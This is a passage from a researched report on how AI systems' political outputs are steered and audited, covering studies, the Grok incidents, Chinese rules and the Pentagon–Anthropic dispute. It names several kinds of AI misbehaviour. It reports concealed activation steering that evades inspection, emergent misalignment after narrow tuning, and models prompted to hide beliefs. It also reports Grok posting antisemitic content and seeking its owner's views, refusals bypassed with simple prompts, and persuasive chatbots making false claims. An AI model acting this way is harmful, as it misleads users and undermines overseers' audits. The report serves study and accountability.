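The number α sets the direction and strength of the push, and setting it to zero restores the original model. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a simple intervention of this kind, which uses the centres of groups of activations, on open-weight models. It reports that the intervention reliably moved the models' political answers in several languages. The method leaves the stored weights and the system prompt unchanged, so an inspector who checked only those would not detect the change.

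### How far a system prompt moves a model

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models with 12 ideological system prompts. The models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen available in May 2026. Each prompt described political views in the second person ("You believe...") in 70 to 250 words. The prompts pushed towards the economic left, the economic right, social liberty or social authority, each at three strengths. The models answered 70 political questions ten times under each prompt and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers.

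The choice of prompt accounted for 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the axis from progress to tradition, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% on either. The prompts' large effect is partly built in, because they were meant to cover a wide range of views. The small effect of the model is more informative, since a model whose answers didn't shift with the prompt would have stood out. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the strongest authoritarian prompt lowered the average score from about 56 to about 6.

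Other researchers had found that the model accounts for more than 90% of the variance, but Bućan and colleagues explain that those researchers kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording. A model can have a stable default position and still shift far from it when an operator gives it a role.

The strongest right-wing economic prompts moved the models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for the strongest left-wing ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that models are easier to move to the right, because six of the seven started on the economic left and had further to go. They ended about 11 points from the right-wing target and 8 from the left-wing one.

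Stronger prompts didn't always move the models further. On the economic axis, five models gave less left-wing answers under the most radical left-wing prompt than under a milder one. The models also tended to move between familiar combinations of views, and to drift back towards them even when a prompt asked for left-wing economics together with traditional social values.

By contrast, *Political Plasticity* (2026) found system prompts largely ineffective, though political material in the user's message did change the answers. Its simplest system prompts were single sentences telling the model to take a left or right position, so the long personas in Bućan and colleagues' test may explain part of the difference. Their test also forced models to choose one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model could not qualify its answer as it might in conversation, which may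 make the movement look larger.

Earlier models were harder to steer. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, added statements of principle to the system prompts of several small models, then asked whether each model would make other statements of the same kind. Adding more principles generally shifted the answers further, but many models shifted more easily in one direction than the other, and some hardly shifted on certain traits. Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Will They Go?*, found that the imbalance persists in newer open-weight models, with 29 of 31 expressing left-leaning positions more faithfully than right-leaning ones.

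### When a prompt conflicts with training

A system prompt can also fail because it conflicts with the model's training. Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, whatever countries were involved. When Qwen was asked who had acted more justifiably, its odds of favouring China fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is a large reduction but still far from neutral.

Different people often control a model's system prompt and its training. A business that builds on Qwen can write its own system prompt, but part of Alibaba's tuning may survive it. Bućan and colleagues measured limits on the views that prompts can produce. They note that an operator can easily change a model's starting position, but if no prompt reaches some combination of views, someone with access to the model's internals has to retrain or otherwise alter it. The developer's influence therefore takes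 longer to exercise than the operator's and is harder to remove.

### Side effects of narrow tuning

The preference-training formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. A trainer who changes those weights to alter answers on one topic may therefore change answers on other topics too. For example, after Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, the models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

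Graham and colleagues asked whether harmless-looking data could have a similar effect. They tuned one version of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and another on the same questions with left-leaning answers. Each version's answers shifted in the expected political direction on topics absent from its training, including criminal justice, the environment and everyday tastes. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

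Some answers were much more extreme than the training data. Graham and colleagues asked open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The original model never gave an extreme answer, but the version tuned on right-leaning economics gave one in 28% of samples. A version tuned on 100 conversations about conservative-coded musical taste gave one in 51%.

The researchers think tuning leads the model to infer what kind of person would write the answers it was trained on, and then to answer other questions as that person would. This fits the shifts across topics but may not be the whole explanation. On a test of extreme left-wing content, the model tuned on right-leaning economics answers scored 0.31, up from 0.11 for the original model. It had become more likely to produce both left-wing and right-wing extreme content, which suggests that tuning also weakened some general restraint.

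A company could cause such a shift by accident. Even a version tuned on deliberately balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original model. Putting five training examples in the system prompt moved answers in the same direction as tuning, but less far, so a developer could use this as an easy early warning before training. Ordinary performance tests would probably miss the problem, because accuracy on a set of school mathematics questions stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

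### What outside audits can find

Auditors usually give a model a political questionnaire and plot its position. This measures the model's default position in one language and one format. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models in English, Spanish and French. The models' broad political classification was fairly stable, but their exact positions changed with the language. Bućan and colleagues recommend that auditors also measure how far prompts can move a model, whether it moves equally in every direction, and where it stops or refuses.

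Kröger and Barkett's audit tests whether a model has changed over time. An auditor asks the model the same open-ended questions several times, then does so again at a later date. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the auditor compares the average lists from the two dates. She then shuffles the answers between the dates many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as different as the original ones, she concludes that the model has changed.

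The test needs no access to the weights or the prompt. Kröger and Barkett tried it on system prompts that gave models a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory, with unaltered prompts as controls. The test classified 95% to 100% of cases correctly. In the conspiracy experiment, the prompts told the models not to reveal the belief, and the questions covered only general politics. The test still caught at least 61 of 62 changes in every model.

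However, an audit that looks for changes can't detect a slant that was there from the start. It also doesn't show which way the answers moved or whether the change matters, and even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can set off an alarm. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who checks 20 topics should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Kröger and Barkett didn't test tuning or retrieval. Any audit of this kind would also miss a slant that appears only for users or topics outside its sample.

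Bladon and Bent's comparison can trace a slant to the tuning stage, but it needs the model's weights from before and after tuning, and developers of closed models release neither. Even with both sets of weights, an auditor can't infer intent from the model's answers and would need the company's instructions to its staff, its training data and a record of who changed what.

### Steering without general intelligence

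None of the seven means requires a generally intelligent system, though the experiments only partly support this. Agiza and colleagues, and Bladon and Bent, studied models that are small enough to run on one graphics processor and far less skilled than a model such as Astra. These models can still write about almost anything, so the studies show that steering works on less skilled models but not whether it works on narrow ones.

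These methods should also work on narrow systems, judging by how they work. For example, the owner of a program that only ranks news headlines can choose its training data, label examples of good rankings and reward it for favouring one party's stories. The preference formula applies unchanged, so under the same reward and β, two headlines with equal chances of coming first would move to 88% and 12%. The owner can also keep some articles out of the program's reach and, if it is a neural network, adjust its activations.

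A system prompt requires a program that can follow written instructions, but even a chatbot that only answers tax questions can do that. The owner of a program that can't, such as a headline ranker, can add a rule to its code instead. Staff apply a written specification when they train the system, so the system doesn't have to understand it.

A single prompt can change a general model's answers about taxes, schools and war, while someone with a hundred narrow tools would have to steer each of them. Prompts may also work better on more capable models, since Miehling and colleagues found larger models generally easier to steer, although Ruiz and colleagues found that larger open-weight models tended to express a narrower range of opinions. Mistakes also spread further in a general model. Tuning it on economics could change its answers about criminal justice, which can't happen with a headline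 ranker because it only orders headlines.

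## Who has steered deployed AI systems, and how?

Companies and governments have already steered AI systems that millions of people use, often with very few people involved. An employee of xAI changed what Grok wrote about South Africa without asking anyone. Chinese regulators decide which chatbots the public may use, and the US defence secretary excluded a supplier that wouldn't lift two limits on its model. But the people in charge often didn't get what they wanted. In Grok's case, outsiders noticed the steering mainly because it was clumsy.

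### Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X, which Musk also owns. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process early on 14 May and changed the system prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic.

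In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found that instruction by asking Grok for its prompt, and xAI removed it. After the May incident xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. People noticed the May change within hours because it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. It might have lasted much longer if it had affected only questions about South Africa.

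The new checks covered employees acting alone, not the company's own decisions. In early July, after Musk had complained about Grok's answers, xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic conspiracy theories and calling itself "MechaHitler", as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) recounts. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and briefly stopped Grok's written replies. It later blamed a software update that was live for 16 hours and had added older instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear causing offence. Grok had therefore imitated the extremists who wrote to it, without any change to its weights.

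The same week, the researcher Simon Willison asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to do this. He guessed that the model had inferred who owned it and searched for the owner's opinion, and xAI gave much the same explanation before changing the prompt. If this explanation is right, Musk's views influenced Grok's answers without anyone deciding that they should.

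The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok to measure the overall shift. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk had more success changing the answer to a single question. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he promised a fix, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

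A larger test followed before the US elections of November 2026, when Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The researchers used the developer API, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ordinary use. The consumer apps at first declined to choose, but Parikh said simple prompts got around the refusals.

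Parikh then repeated 30 races with web search switched off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that Grok declined 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three. Grok's Republican preference therefore seems to depend on what it searched for and found. With search on, 39% of its answers drew on a Christian conservative voter guide. Thirty races is a small sample, but this is good evidence that retrieval can slant a deployed model.

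Grok's slant is poor evidence that anyone intended it. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers couldn't read or remove, and these may or may not have included instructions on where to look. GPT's slant was even larger, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted it.

Musk's company, xAI, also decides what people may do with Grok. Around the new year of 2026, users had it produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. *grok*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Bode, describes how Musk first joined in with a picture of himself in a bikini and later warned that people who made illegal images would face consequences. Reporters, police and people who sued xAI put pressure on the company. By July 2026, xAI was itself suing a user.

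### China's content rules

China steers chatbots by law. Seven agencies issued interim rules for generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. The rules require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. A developer whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

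A 2024 technical standard set numerical requirements for developers. They must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. The state sets these targets, and each company's staff decide how to meet them, whether by choosing data, tuning the model or filtering its answers.

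In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones when the questions were in English, so a shortage of critical text in Chinese can't be the whole explanation. The study can't show how much of the difference China's rules require and how much comes from companies being more cautious than the rules demand.

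The rules have less effect once a developer publishes a model's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. The Chinese government can keep that version off the Chinese market, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### Differences between makers and languages

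Regulators wrote one cause of slant into the Chinese rules, so it is fairly easy to identify. Most models come with no such record. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024 preprint; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East without asking them for opinions.

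The researchers chose 3,991 political figures who had Wikipedia summaries in all six official languages of the United Nations. They asked each model to describe each person in whichever of those languages it supported, without revealing what they were studying. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They had also tagged the figures using 61 categories, such as support for the European Union or hostility to it, so they could average a model's ratings for each category.

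A principal component analysis of these averages found one dominant dimension, which explained 54.7% of the variance and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and those of two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative extreme. Chinese models questioned in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much more favourably than American models questioned in English did. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The American models also differed significantly from one another, mainly over progressive values.

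Buyl and colleagues' title says that models reflect their creators' ideology, which is fair if "reflect" doesn't mean "carry out". The same model, with the same owner, took different positions in different languages, so the text available in each language probably explains part of the pattern. Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American ones in English therefore mixes the influence of the creator with that of the language. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so one that read neutral prose as praise would look more favourable to its subjects than it was. Only two of the 19 models came from Arab countries.

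Teuken's German developers said they wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and its answers in French and Spanish stood out as progressive. The developers may have steered it deliberately, but a simpler explanation is that Teuken learned from more European text.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried to use its buying power to make models neutral. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that lets federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and whose developers have not intentionally built partisan or ideological judgements into them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out, so it isn't neutral about which biases matter most.

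The White House budget office followed with instructions on 11 December. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and had to write the two principles into contracts. They also have to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how a model was built and tested. Suppliers must also be asked to provide a way to report bad answers. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

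Unlike the Chinese standard, the instructions set no pass rate, and they cover only what the government buys. They also depend on the developer's intent, so a company whose model chose Democrats in 97% of races could reply that it never intended this. The Convovo result came 15 months after the order, so the order has not removed political slants from the market, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of the versions that agencies use.

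### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest dispute so far was about what a model may be used for, and the main record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for these agencies were looser than the commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

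In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its limits on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

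On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks.

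On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic denied in a follow-up statement that it wanted any part in operational decisions.

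Anthropic's veto was weaker than Hegseth suggested. The company could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not change the model or switch it off after delivery. Its two limits were only promises in a contract. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called in real time, which would have given the company a say in particular cases. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

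OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI says its contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. These limits sound very similar to the ones the Pentagon punished Anthropic for, though the two companies' terms may differ in their exact wording and in who decides whether a use is allowed.

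Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation did not fit that law, and that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The official justification was a four-page memo that described the company as hostile. Two days after the date on the memo, its author emailed Anthropic saying they were "very close" to a deal.

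The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth reasonably feared a refusal during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had found this incident much less alarming, because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the law required malicious intent.

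The Washington ruling treats training as a form of control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The same is true of almost any developer, so the government might use the law against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns.

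For now the Washington designation stands, while a permanent injunction blocks the one challenged in California. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing in a brief that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons later (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

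On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing in the Anthropic risk suit, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

### Who could say no

The number of people needed varied a great deal, and the table gives the smallest number that the public record supports.

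| Case | Who decided | People needed | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | An unnamed employee | One | Users noticed, and xAI reversed it |
| Grok's prompt, July 2025 | xAI | Not public, perhaps one or two | Public anger, and xAI withdrew it |
| Chinese content rules | Seven agencies, then each developer's staff | Many | Retrained open-weight copies abroad |
| US order on "woke AI" | The president, then the budget office and agencies | One to sign, many to apply | Covers only federal purchases |
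| Anthropic's two limits | Anthropic's leaders | A few | No technical enforcement, and rival suppliers |
| Exclusion of Anthropic | Hegseth, with papers from three officials | Four | A court blocked one of two designations |

Owners could reverse changes fastest. xAI, for example, could undo a prompt change the same day, whoever had made it. The Chinese state can stop a service before launch. The American government could refuse to buy, and it threatened to force Anthropic to sell on its terms. It did not do so, but the Defense Production Act is still law.

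Staff have found it much easier to change a system than to stop their employer from selling one. One person was able to alter Grok, but in 2018 Google agreed not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage only after thousands of its employees protested. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026, but they acted in a personal capacity and the brief bound neither company.

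Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of uses it objected to, but the company lost a customer. Anthropic could not control how the military used other companies' models, and Hegseth had told it in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. One developer's refusal would constrain a government far more if no rival had a comparable system to sell.

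## Does steering AI systems steer people?

Companies and governments fight over what AI systems produce largely because they expect it to change what people think. In experiments, a feed algorithm shifted some users' political priorities by about 5 percentage points in seven weeks, and chatbots instructed to persuade moved opinions by about 13 points in 15 minutes. But most of the chatbots' effect had faded ten months later, and nobody has measured what a deliberately slanted assistant does to a whole population.

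### The feeds on X and Facebook

A feed algorithm is a narrow system that chooses which posts a social network user sees, and in what order. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's algorithm without the company's help. In summer 2023, X users could choose between the algorithm's feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end.

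About three-quarters of these people were already using the algorithm, so only the other 1,206 could show the effect of switching it on. The researchers measured how far each person prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Those who switched to the algorithm averaged 42.5%, compared with 37.8% for those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The algorithm also made people 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It did not change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party.

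Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of this. Among the 3,759 people who began on the algorithmic feed, those who switched to the chronological one ended up with much the same opinions as those who stayed.

The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. By the end, even the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

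This helps to explain an earlier result that seemed to show feed algorithms had no political influence. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for some users. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change. The Meta experiment only switched an algorithm off, and on X that had no effect either. Removing an algorithm after years of use can't show what it did during those years.

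Other explanations are possible. Meta's algorithms may simply have had less political effect than X's. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to the same posts than other users do, perhaps because they want more control over what they see. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

The X experiment doesn't show that Musk intended the shift. It took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content under Twitter's previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, who was not involved in the experiment, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift may be a by-product of ranking posts by how much reaction they get. Posts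 in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one.

An owner who wanted a political effect could probably produce one that X's own ranking did not. In another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down the feed. Unlike X's own ranking, this changed how people felt about the opposing party.

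### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that other people wrote, a chatbot can write a new argument in reply to each objection. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a preprint that *Science* later published, tested what makes such arguments persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, usually for several minutes, about one of 707 political issues. They then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

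A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, while appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much compute added about 1.6 points.

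Tuning could matter more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equally large but tuned differently, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers also trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the program picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need a frontier model.

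The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, but a larger share of those claims was false. When researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, because one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make information up. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs short of true ones.

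Part of the effect lasted. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift that GPT-4o had caused was still there.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

These results don't show whether a chatbot is better than a good human campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed a British policy issue by text with either a chatbot or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

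The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. The best performers in most groups could win £1,000, and the debaters were paid to research issues they chose themselves. Some persuaders had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
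|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it. Among people who had initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

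Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This suggests that a human with more time, or a team with prepared answers, might do much better than the debaters did. The debaters were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, who may find a friend or a family doctor harder to ignore.

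Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). So the accuracy of what a persuasive chatbot says depends mainly on the people who build and instruct it.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their policy issues, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

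Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and give real money. Hackenburg and colleagues say the study showed that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information do less to produce political action.

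In their own fourth experiment, a chatbot did change behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The experiment also asked people to give up at most £1, which is much easier to give up than a vote.

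### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied something closer to this ordinary use. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from a set of 65, and the rest discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for proposals about US politics and 1.30 points for proposals about chatbots. These figures include the normal variation in how people answer the same question twice, so the chatbots' own effect was smaller.

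To judge whether this influence was good, the researchers compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups before answering again. Organisers had already run such polls on the same 65 proposals. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations, but not after the conversations about travel.

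This is reassuring, but the two processes could still lead people to different opinions. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a chatbot changes it by +0.7, +0.5 and +0.3. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, because each drop of 1 in the first set goes with a drop of 0.2 in the second. Yet the chatbot increases support for the third proposal, while deliberation reduces it. The study also measured opinions only before and after a single conversation, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

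An assistant can influence people even when they aren't discussing anything with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to agree with the assistant in a survey afterwards.

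Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues tested the same idea on more serious subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes their two experiments, with 2,582 people in all. Attitudes moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote without it, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Showing people a list of arguments for the same position had less effect. Both teams surveyed people soon after they finished writing, so their results don't show how long the change lasts.

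In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) offers an explanation for why suggestions work so well. Interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions showed that people spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, and less on coming up with ideas. Unlike someone arguing with a chatbot, who knows there is an argument, they didn't notice any influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

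### Why the effects don't scale with the number of users

Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users and its owner tunes it to oppose a new tax. The owner could not expect to move all of them by the 12.9 points found in the experiments, because the researchers paid every participant to have a long conversation about the issue. If 2% of the assistant's users had such a conversation about the tax, the average shift across all users would be about 0.26 points. If that shift faded as it did in the follow-up, only 0.04 points would be left ten months later.

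The 2% figure is invented, but attention is a real limit. The median conversation in the policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people spend that long on a tax they weren't already interested in. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person. An unpersuasive advertisement may therefore have more effect overall than a persuasive chatbot if far more people see it.

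If an assistant's slant became well known, users who disliked it could also switch assistants. Those who stayed would already agree with the slant, so their opinions could shift less. Outside a laboratory, the tax's supporters have chatbots, advertisements and friends to make their case too, so some of the influence would cancel out. Less of it would cancel out if both sides depended on the same company's models and the company let only one side use them to full effect.

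Some of these corrections could be too large. People return to an assistant many times, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. A shift of a fraction of a point could also decide a close vote. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help much, since studies so far have not found that it makes them less persuasive.

The X experiment needs fewer corrections because its participants used the platform as they normally would, for seven weeks, while hearing from everyone else who wanted to influence them. Its 4.7 points are therefore a better guide to real life than the chatbots' 12.9, though only for active users who had not been using the algorithm. On this evidence, a narrow system that people look at every day could have more political influence than a very persuasive chatbot that they rarely consult about politics.

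### Could a few models narrow the range of opinion?

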